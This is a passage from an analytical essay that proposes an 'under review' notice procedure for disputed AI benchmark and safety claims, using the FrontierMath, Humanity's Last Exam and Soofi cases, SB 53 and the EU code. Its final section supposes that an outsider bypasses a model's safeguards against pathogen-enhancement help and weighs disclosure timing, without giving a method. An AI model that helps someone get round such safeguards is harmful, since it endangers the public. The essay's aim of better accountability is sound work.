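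A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch AI had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and kept the problems off online writing tools to prevent leaks, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch AI contractor wrote the post.

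Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply under the post. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder". OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

In its later statement, Epoch AI said that it had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement and received it only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. OpenAI and Epoch AI therefore share responsibility for the secrecy.

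The replies also differed on whether one safeguard, a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, already existed. Besiroglu described it as existing, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the organisation was still developing it. The mathematician personally thought that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own test.

Branford and Kraft argue that the deal undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking and that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes too far, because Epoch AI later published a much lower score for the released o3, which a maintainer controlled by its funder would hardly have done. But nobody could have known this in December 2024, when readers had to decide how much to trust the 25% score.

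An undisclosed conflict can also make honest corrections look suspicious. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. It re-graded saved answers to one and re-ran the other on every model that had scored over 10% on that tier. Every model it lists as solving either problem was OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both, a difference of about four percentage points on a set of 48. OpenAI's models were probably better at these problems. The dated changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains what was wrong and which models benefited. If Epoch AI had raised its funder's scores without an explanation, few people would have believed the reason was innocent.

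That page now includes disclosures that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept editorial control and published a score of 2% on the hardest tier. A notice about a disputed score should include the same kind of disclosure about its issuer.

### Meta's AI chief and Humanity's Last Exam

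A 2026 complaint concerned Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test he helped create while running the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists Wang among the organisers, and the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), credits Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

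Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses the test to measure the model's knowledge and its calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Muse Spark 1.1 had the lowest calibration error of the five models compared. The report's entry on the test gives the number of questions, the model that graded the answers and the websites that Meta blocked, but not Wang's part in creating the test. The test's organising team also included a Nathaniel Li, and the contact for Meta's report has the same name.

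Meta has a reasonable defence. Unlike the FrontierMath contract, Wang's role was never secret, since it is on the first page of the paper. Meta says it followed the official procedure. When an outsider, Artificial Analysis (2026), ran the test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 45%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (44%). These scores don't rule out training on the questions, but any developer could have done that, because the main set is public.

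A conflict of interest alone doesn't justify an expression of concern, because it isn't evidence that a score is wrong. A sentence in Meta's report disclosing the connection would be enough. That sentence should also cover the two results Meta took from Scale AI's leaderboards, on SWE-Bench Pro and a test of tool use called MCP Atlas. Readers might otherwise mistake these for independent checks, although Wang founded Scale AI and Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025.

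The conflict would matter much more if someone produced evidence against one of Meta's scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Scale AI would then be poorly placed to decide whether to publish a notice, so the Center for AI Safety would have to decide without it.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Outsiders also need somewhere to send an objection. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and many colleagues called for standard reports of flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and a shared service to pass the reports on. They have since built a prototype of that service. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype and surveys 12 existing reporting systems.

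The forms used by the surveyed systems range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on one from MITRE, a US research organisation. Only three systems let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several companies' models. Readers of a system card may therefore never hear about a problem that a critic has reported to the developer.

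FLARE-AI reduces the work of reporting. A user fills in at least six fields, and the software produces a report in a standard format and suggests who should receive it. The user can then send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once, but FLARE-AI keeps no central copy.

This would help with some disputed safety claims. If a developer claims in a system card that a model refuses to give instructions for a weapon, a report showing how to get them is direct evidence against the claim. But Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an inflated mathematics score doesn't fit that definition well. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These questions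 are sensible for sorting urgent reports, but they don't identify a published claim that may be wrong.

Adoption of FLARE-AI is partial so far. The team worked with organisations including CERT (a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University), MITRE, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several partners have committed to receiving reports through the service. A demonstration version is online. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the service increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and they say that legal protection for researchers remains essential. Even if everyone adopted FLARE-AI, it would deliver complaints to possible issuers without requiring any of them to publish a notice.

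### A conference track for refutations

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have no permanent editor who could attach a notice to a paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest conferences can't make authors withdraw a paper after acceptance and generally have no way to add a correction. So critics turn to blogs and social media, where their objections are easy to miss. For example, researchers have cited a paper on the Doc2Vec method nearly 14,000 times, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. A reader would have to piece this together from scattered online comments.

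Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would ask for strong evidence against a paper's central claims and reject complaints about minor details. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would try to link the critique to the original paper. The track is closer to ICMJE's exchange of letters than to an expression of concern, because the critic must make a complete case before readers see anything.

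NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, published the proposal in 2025 but has not adopted it. Instead, it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its December 2026 meeting, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Researchers can present careful attempts to repeat published results, including failed ones, if the journal TMLR has already accepted their papers. This is an improvement, but it covers only part of what Schaeffer and colleagues want, because they are also concerned about papers that draw misleading conclusions from reproducible results.

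The track is also too slow to warn readers. Papers needed a decision from TMLR by 30 September to appear at a meeting that begins on 6 December. And a critique linked to a conference paper wouldn't reach people who read system cards, since developers publish those on their own websites.

### What the law requires

Neither California's main law on advanced AI nor the European Union's code of practice requires anyone to mark a claim as disputed, but both make it riskier for a developer to ignore a serious complaint about safety.

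California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report with each new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any role outside evaluators played, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A system card can serve as this report. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. The full text could help an investigator later, but developers don't have to keep the model's saved answers under this rule unless they were in the document.

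The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts a developer's good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators added this exemption to an earlier draft and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the penalty applies only to large developers (California *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025).

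Suppose a developer states that its model would be little help in making a biological weapon, and an outsider then gets a much higher score from the same model on the developer's own test. The original statement was probably lawful if the developer had tested the model carefully. Repeating it without qualification after seeing the new result would be harder to defend as reasonable. A visible note about the dispute could therefore protect the developer, but a cautious lawyer might worry that it would look like an admission. An inflated score on a mathematics test would normally fall outside the ban.

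California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. From 2027 the state will publish annual reports based on anonymised, combined information, according to DLA Piper. These may show that incidents are becoming more common, but the reader of a particular system card won't learn from them that somebody has contested it.

In Europe, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter applies only to models that could pose very large-scale risks. Its drafters assumed this chapter would affect about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

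Companies that sign the code's safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining how they assessed and reduced a model's risks, as Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes. They must update the report, with a dated changelog, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting those risks. A credible complaint about elicitation could meet this condition, so the code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a response.

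However, the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could revise its safety case after a complaint, record the change properly and meet its obligations without readers learning that anyone had objected. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers would make the Commission a well-informed issuer of notices, but the code doesn't call for it to publish them.

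### Defamation threats and complaints from rivals

Any issuer other than the developer has to consider whether it might be sued for defamation. The US court ruling that treated four journal expressions of concern as opinion offers some reassurance. A hosting site in the United States also has broad protection for what its users post, but not for a warning it writes itself.

English law is less favourable to those who issue notices about AI results. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company that sues must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss, which a warning during a major launch might do. The Act gives special protection to statements in scientific or academic journals if the editor and an independent expert have reviewed them. This protection probably wouldn't cover a leaderboard or repository, which might therefore face a greater risk than a journal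 that published the same words.

Even a weak legal claim can be expensive to fight, and a small repository might remove a notice as soon as it received a lawyer's letter. An issuer's best protection is probably to state facts it can prove and avoid guessing at motives. "An outside tester got 55%, and the developer has not released its settings" is safer and more useful than "the developer inflated its score".

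Rivals could misuse notices by complaining on the day of a launch. If the notice stayed up for two weeks, the model might lose its place in the rankings before the issuer cleared it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that critics might organise campaigns against highly cited papers. They also cite a refutation whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

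Anonymous reporting protects researchers who fear losing access to a model, but a competitor could also use it to hide its identity. An issuer could accept anonymous complaints but publish a notice only after someone with no stake in the outcome has checked the evidence.

Competitors should be able to complain about a result, because they often know the most about a test. The OpenAI employees who criticised xAI's chart had an obvious interest in making Grok 3 look worse, but they were right that a score was missing. Google's researchers were also right to point out Igor Markov's commercial interest in the chip-design dispute. Readers needed to know about that interest, but also whether the older methods produced better layouts.

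## A notice for AI results worked through from complaint to closure

Nobody has tried the procedure proposed here. It combines COPE's test for issuing an expression of concern, NISO's rules for linking one and the CVE Program's deadlines, adapted where an AI score differs from a paper. The deadlines and costs are judgements, and an issuer could reasonably choose others. The maintainer of a benchmark would normally issue a notice about its scores, but somebody would first have to agree to issue one about a safety claim.

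### Making a complaint

Anyone could complain, including a competitor. COPE's *Dealing with concerns about the integrity of published research* (2023) advises journals to investigate concerns however they arrive, and an issuer should likewise accept a complaint that began as a thread on X. The issuer would publish any interest the complainant has in the outcome.

The complaint would have to identify one published claim, include a saved copy of the page, and give evidence that somebody else can check. The copy is needed because launch pages change. Forlini could show how OpenAI's had changed only because an internet archive had kept snapshots. Evidence would include test questions found in the training data, a wrong answer key, or the logs of a second run. A feeling that a score is too good would not be enough, nor would an unreported setting, because nearly all published results leave out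 at least one.

The complainant would also say what evidence could settle the matter. If none could, because the two sides disagree about what "harmless" means, the dispute belongs in a published exchange of letters.

### The developer's reply

The developer would have five working days to reply, though the reply wouldn't have to resolve the dispute. COPE's 2023 advice calls it good practice to have a policy with a timeline for responses. Five days should be enough to find the settings and saved answers from a recent run, but not to repeat an expensive test.

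A developer that accepts the complaint would get another five working days to publish a dated correction, and the issuer wouldn't publish a notice if the developer met that deadline. If the developer contests the complaint, asks for more time or doesn't answer, the issuer would decide on the evidence it has. The issuer wouldn't treat silence as proof of a fault, but could report it in any notice.

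NISO asks publishers to make reasonable efforts to show authors a retraction notice before it appears. A developer should get the same courtesy, with a day to point out factual errors but no power to block publication.

### How sure the issuer should be

COPE's standard that a concern should be "substantial and credible" leaves a lot to the editor's judgment. A rough calculation can make it more definite. A fault counts as serious here if correcting it would change a decision that a reader might sensibly base on the claim. Let *p* be the probability that the result has a serious fault, *F* the harm from flagging a sound result, and *S* the harm from leaving a faulty one unflagged.

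- If the issuer flags the result, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
- If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pS*.
- Flagging is better when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Suppose an unflagged bad score does four times as much harm as a needless flag, so that *F* = 1 and *S* = 4. The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%. At *p* = 30%, the expected harm is 0.7 from flagging and 1.2 from doing nothing. At *p* = 10%, the figures are 0.9 and 0.4, so the issuer should not flag the score.

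So an issuer could be right to publish a notice about a result it believes is probably sound, which is a good reason for the notice not to suggest guilt.

If 5% of scores have a serious fault before anyone complains, the odds of a fault are 1 to 19. To reach the 20% threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4, the evidence would have to be nearly five times as likely to turn up for a faulty score as for a sound one (19/4 = 4.75). A careful rerun that comes out far below the published score would easily meet this. The 5% is a guess, though it fits with Epoch AI finding no significant gap in its comparison of eight developers' GPQA scores. But even if 20% of such scores were seriously wrong, eight sound ones in a row would still occur about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

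A wrong safety claim can do much more damage. With *S* = 19 the threshold falls to 5%, and with *S* = 99 it falls to 1%. If 5% of safety claims are faulty, the issuer has reason to flag all of them before receiving any complaint. A warning on every claim would be useless, so the procedure requires a specific complaint as well as a probability above the threshold.

The formula also assumes that a notice prevents all the harm from a bad result, which the citation studies give little reason to expect. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *eS*). With *F* = 1 and *S* = 4, the threshold is 33% for a notice that prevents half the harm and 50% for one that prevents a quarter. An issuer whose notices few people read should publish fewer of them or, preferably, make them easier to see.

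Several other things are missing. The developer bears most of *F* and users bear most of *S*, so they will disagree about the ratio. Each extra notice makes readers pay less attention to the others. Flags may also lead developers to publish less of their training data, and *p* is somebody's opinion. An issuer could at least fix its ratio before any case arises, so it can't pick one to suit the company involved, and record its estimate of *p* each time. After a few dozen cases, people could check whether about 30% of the results it had rated at 30% turned out to be faulty.

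### What the notice says

The sample below shows how a notice about o3's FrontierMath score might have read if someone had complained on 21 April 2025 and OpenAI had not supplied its saved answers within a week. The notice is invented, but the facts about the two tests are real.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Under review since 29 April 2025 |
| Claim | OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2% of FrontierMath (announced 20 December 2024) |
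| Model version | The December 2024 preview, which OpenAI has not released |
| Benchmark version | Not stated; possibly the 180-problem set of 26 November 2024 |
| Kind of doubt | Test conditions. The released o3 scored about 10% on a set of 290 problems |
| Not alleged | That OpenAI misreported its own run |
| Evidence requested | Saved answers, problem set, number of attempts, computing budget and tools |
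| Developer's reply | The released o3 is a different model with less computing power per question. No saved answers received |
| Advice | Do not treat 25.2% as the score of the released o3 |
| Issuer's interests | Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money |
| Next review | 29 May 2025 |

The model version needs its own line because OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models, as ARC Prize noted. The benchmark version needs one too, since the two scores may come from different sets of problems.

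The notice would state the kind of doubt, chosen from a short fixed list: misreported number, faulty test, contamination, test conditions, or unsupported conclusion. Software could then treat each kind differently. A program that ranks models might leave out a score flagged for contamination but keep one flagged for its test conditions, with a mark beside it.

"Under review" is a better label than "expression of concern" because it avoids the stigma that a contributor to COPE's forum complained about. The 20% threshold works only if issuers will publish well before they are sure something is wrong.

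### How the label follows the score

The label would give the status, the kind of doubt, a date and a link to the notice. Adding it to the issuer's own leaderboard is simple, but most people see a score somewhere else.

The format described in *Every Eval Ever* could carry the label with small changes. One record can hold several results from the same run, and each result can have its own identifier. The label should attach to the result, because labeling the whole record would also mark scores that nobody has questioned. The identifier is currently optional and would have to be required for any disputed result.

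The label also needs its own field, because software can easily skip `additional_details`. The repository's maintainers treat adding an optional field as a routine decision that doesn't need the formal proposal required for larger changes. But when they designed the format, they included only fields that some existing framework or published result already reported, so a leaderboard would probably have to start using the label before they added a field for it.

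The repository also has programs that copy scores from public leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, and these could copy the label too. Copies made before the notice are harder to handle, but each record must include its creation time, so a program could list every copy older than the notice and check it again. NISO recommends that publishers send changes of status to other databases automatically or on an agreed schedule. Sending these updates is just as important when an issuer clears a result, since otherwise the old warning would remain in the copies.

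In ordinary text, the label would have to appear beside the number, as in "25.2% (under review)", much as SPEC requires "est." beside an estimated speed. A maintainer could require this in its benchmark's terms of use, but the requirement would not apply to news stories or to developers who never agreed to the terms.

### How a notice closes

Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) complained that expressions of concern can linger indefinitely and leave researchers unsure what to make of a flagged paper. A review date would partly fix this. On that date, about a month after publication, the issuer would either close the case or explain why it needs one more month. If it did neither, the software would change the label to "review overdue", which would put some of the embarrassment on the issuer.

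There would be four endings:

- Corrected. The publisher changes the number or the claim and keeps the old one on record with the reason.
- Withdrawn. The publisher takes the result back without replacing it.
- Cleared. The evidence answers the complaint. The label disappears from the score, and the notice stays online with the outcome and a date.
- Cannot be resolved. The evidence no longer exists, the model is no longer available, or whoever holds the evidence won't share it.

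When a case ends unresolved, the notice has to give which of these reasons applies, because a university group that lost its logs in a disk failure has done something quite different from a company that has its logs and refuses to show them. The label on the score would change from "under review" to "unresolved", so that nobody thought the investigation was still going on. New evidence could reopen the case.

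A newer model would not close a notice, and neither would a new version of the benchmark.

### The reworded GPQA questions

The Soofi consortium would have avoided a notice. The Decoder published its article on Monday 13 July 2026 and added an update about the leaked questions on Friday 24 July, nine working days later. By then the consortium had confirmed the fault and removed the scores. The procedure gives a developer that accepts a complaint ten working days, so the consortium would have met the deadline even if somebody had complained on the first day.

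Under the procedure, readers would have learned about the contamination at about the same time as they did, but the correction would have had to appear on every page where the developer made the claim. The project's web page still didn't mention the incident in late August.

Such a correction should also explain how much of the original claim still holds. Soofi S's advertised lead over Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design, was 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. On the English average that Droste and colleagues recalculated, Soofi S leads by 0.6 points (77.3 to 76.7). Its lead on the German average is 4.6 points. Readers who want a German model still have a good reason to choose Soofi S, but its English science score is no longer a reason to choose it.

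Going ten days without a warning was a drawback, since people were reading about the model all that time. But an earlier notice would have gone up before the consortium had a fair chance to check its data, and would have come down within days.

### o3 on FrontierMath

A complaint in December 2024 would probably have failed. OpenAI had already said that the score came from using an unusually large amount of computing. Its funding of the benchmark and its access to most of the problems were reasons for suspicion but not evidence that the score was wrong.

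The evidence came on 18 April 2025, when Epoch AI published its score of about 10% for the released model. Chance could not explain the gap between that score and 25.2%. The issuer still couldn't have known whether the 25.2% was accurate for the preview, but it could have been nearly certain that the figure did not describe the o3 that customers could use, though many customers would have read it that way. That degree of certainty is far above the 20% threshold.

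On 22 April ARC Prize reported OpenAI's confirmation that the two models differed, so the notice a week later would have added little about the model itself. But it would have put that explanation beside the score and asked OpenAI for the saved answers and the other run conditions. By the end of May, readers would have known whether OpenAI had supplied them. If it had, Epoch AI could have graded the answers itself and perhaps cleared the score for the preview. Otherwise the case would probably have ended as "cannot be resolved".

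All this would have come four months after the announcement, when the 25.2% score had already had most of its effect as publicity. Outsiders can't produce contrary evidence about a model that only its developer can run, so notices about results on unreleased models will usually come late. A maintainer could do better by refusing from the start to list such a score without the saved answers.

### The FrontierMath audit

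Before its audit, Epoch AI had re-reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. After the audit, it corrected or removed 42% of the problems. An issuer relying on the earlier estimate would have treated a complaint about one wrong answer as routine, since a 5% error rate can't move a score by more than about five points. The procedure would not have uncovered the problem, which Epoch AI found by checking its own benchmark.

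Once the review had begun, Epoch AI could have used the threshold to decide when to tell readers. If it had checked the problems in random order, it would have expected two or three faulty problems among the first 50 at the old estimate. If the review flagged them at the rate it eventually reported, about a third, it would have found around 17. Even if half of those flags were mistaken, the scores would clearly have been in doubt with only a seventh of the benchmark checked. Epoch AI told readers on 11 May 2026. The procedure might have let it do so weeks earlier if the review was slow, or no earlier if the software went through all 350 problems in a day.

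One notice would have covered every score and listed the kind of doubt as "faulty test", so that no developer appeared to be at fault. It would also have included a warning that the scores were probably too low and a review date of about 11 June. Epoch AI published the corrected version on 12 June, one day after that date.

Closing the notice would have taken longer. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI announced new scores for a selection of notable models and said it would add others shortly. It also reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar, so anyone holding an old score could still use it to compare models.

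The models without a new score would have needed separate treatment. Where only the stored answer was wrong, Epoch AI could have regraded a model's saved answers, as it had done for one problem in January 2026. Where the problem itself had changed, the model would have had to attempt it again, which is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model. Some old scores would therefore have ended as "cannot be resolved" because of errors in the test, though nobody was at fault.

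### Whether developers can simply correct the page

A journal article is supposed to stay fixed after publication, but a developer can edit a launch post in a minute, so corrections alone might seem enough for AI results.

This objection holds whenever the publisher knows the right answer, as in the Soofi case and with most misreported numbers. But the correction has to leave a record. Forlini's snapshots show that OpenAI's launch page gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, then 78%, and then 83% by the following evening. These scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on 41 scored problems. GPT-6 Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead went from about 10 points to 20 and back to 15. Someone who read the page once would not know that the lead had changed. A notice would have been far too slow to help, but OpenAI could have added a dated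 list of changes in a few minutes.

Quiet corrections can hide important facts as well as numbers, because few people reread a paper to look for changes. Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's funding in a footnote added in the fifth update of its research paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

The objection fails when nobody yet knows what the correct page would contain. Epoch AI couldn't correct its scores on 11 May because it hadn't finished checking the problems. In the o3 case, OpenAI may have believed its page needed no correction.

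### Whether models change too fast

The procedure takes at least a week to produce a notice and about a month to close one. A model can lose its place in a ranking sooner than that, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The objection that the procedure is too slow is therefore mostly right for disputes about who leads a ranking in launch week. A developer that exaggerated would already have had the publicity, and the notice would mainly help people studying the record later.

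The formula can account for this. If people will rely on a score for another 20 days and a notice takes 10 days to appear, the notice can prevent at most half of the remaining harm, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If they will rely on the score for only another 10 days, the notice would appear too late to help.

Benchmarks last longer than rankings. FrontierMath had been in use for about 18 months when Epoch AI warned readers about it. Safety claims can also last, particularly for open-weight models, which people may run for years after the developer has moved on. An issuer with limited time should handle disputes about benchmarks and safety claims first, even though launch-week scores will attract most of the complaints.

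### Whether there would be too many flags

If software flagged every conflict automatically, there would be too many notices to handle, because more than half of the cases that Reuel and colleagues could compare had scores more than 5% apart. Requiring a specific complaint should greatly reduce the number. About 0.3% of recent CVE records are under dispute, and the same share of the 102,000 results in Reuel and colleagues' collection would be about 300. If each took two days, which is a guess, they would occupy roughly three people for a year. This seems manageable for the field as a whole, though not for a single volunteer project.

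The number of notices is a bigger problem for safety claims because the threshold for issuing one is so low. Even an issuer that required evidence about the particular conclusion would probably publish more notices than readers could follow.

The opposite worry is that unflagged results would look sound. Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with news headlines gives some reason to expect this, and a procedure that waits for complaints will leave most bad scores unmarked. This is a valid objection to a system with only one label, but a second label, such as "no independent check", would address much of it with little effort. *Every Eval Ever*'s format already records whether the developer or somebody else ran each test, so a program could add the label without anyone making a judgement. The label would be accurate, though tiresome because it would appear on nearly every score.

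### Whether a safety notice could help attackers

Suppose an outsider finds that a model will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, although its system card claims the safeguards prevent this. Even if a notice left out the method, attackers would learn from it that one exists and know where to focus their efforts.

This harm arises when the complaint is right, because the notice draws attention to a real weakness. If we call it *D*, the expected harm of flagging now is (1 − *p*)*F* + *pD*, and the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *S* − *D*), provided that *S* is larger than *D*. With *F* = 1, *S* = 19 and *D* = 10, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. If *D* is as large as *S*, the issuer should never publish, however strong the evidence.

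So the objection succeeds, at least for a while, when the outsider has found a working way round a safeguard. The outsider should report it privately, and the issuer should hold the notice back while the developer repairs the fault. The delay needs a limit, perhaps 30 days, or a developer could keep a false claim online by never finishing the repair. After that, the issuer would have to estimate *D* again. Open-weight models are harder, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and waiting doesn't make the weakness less useful to an attacker.

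Many disputes about safety claims involve no such secret. If a developer reports a low score on a hacking test and outsiders get a much higher one with better tools, a notice can give both scores without describing any attack. The same applies to a notice about a missing threshold or an unexplained conclusion. A developer that cites security to block such a notice should have to tell the issuer, in confidence, which sentence would help an attacker.
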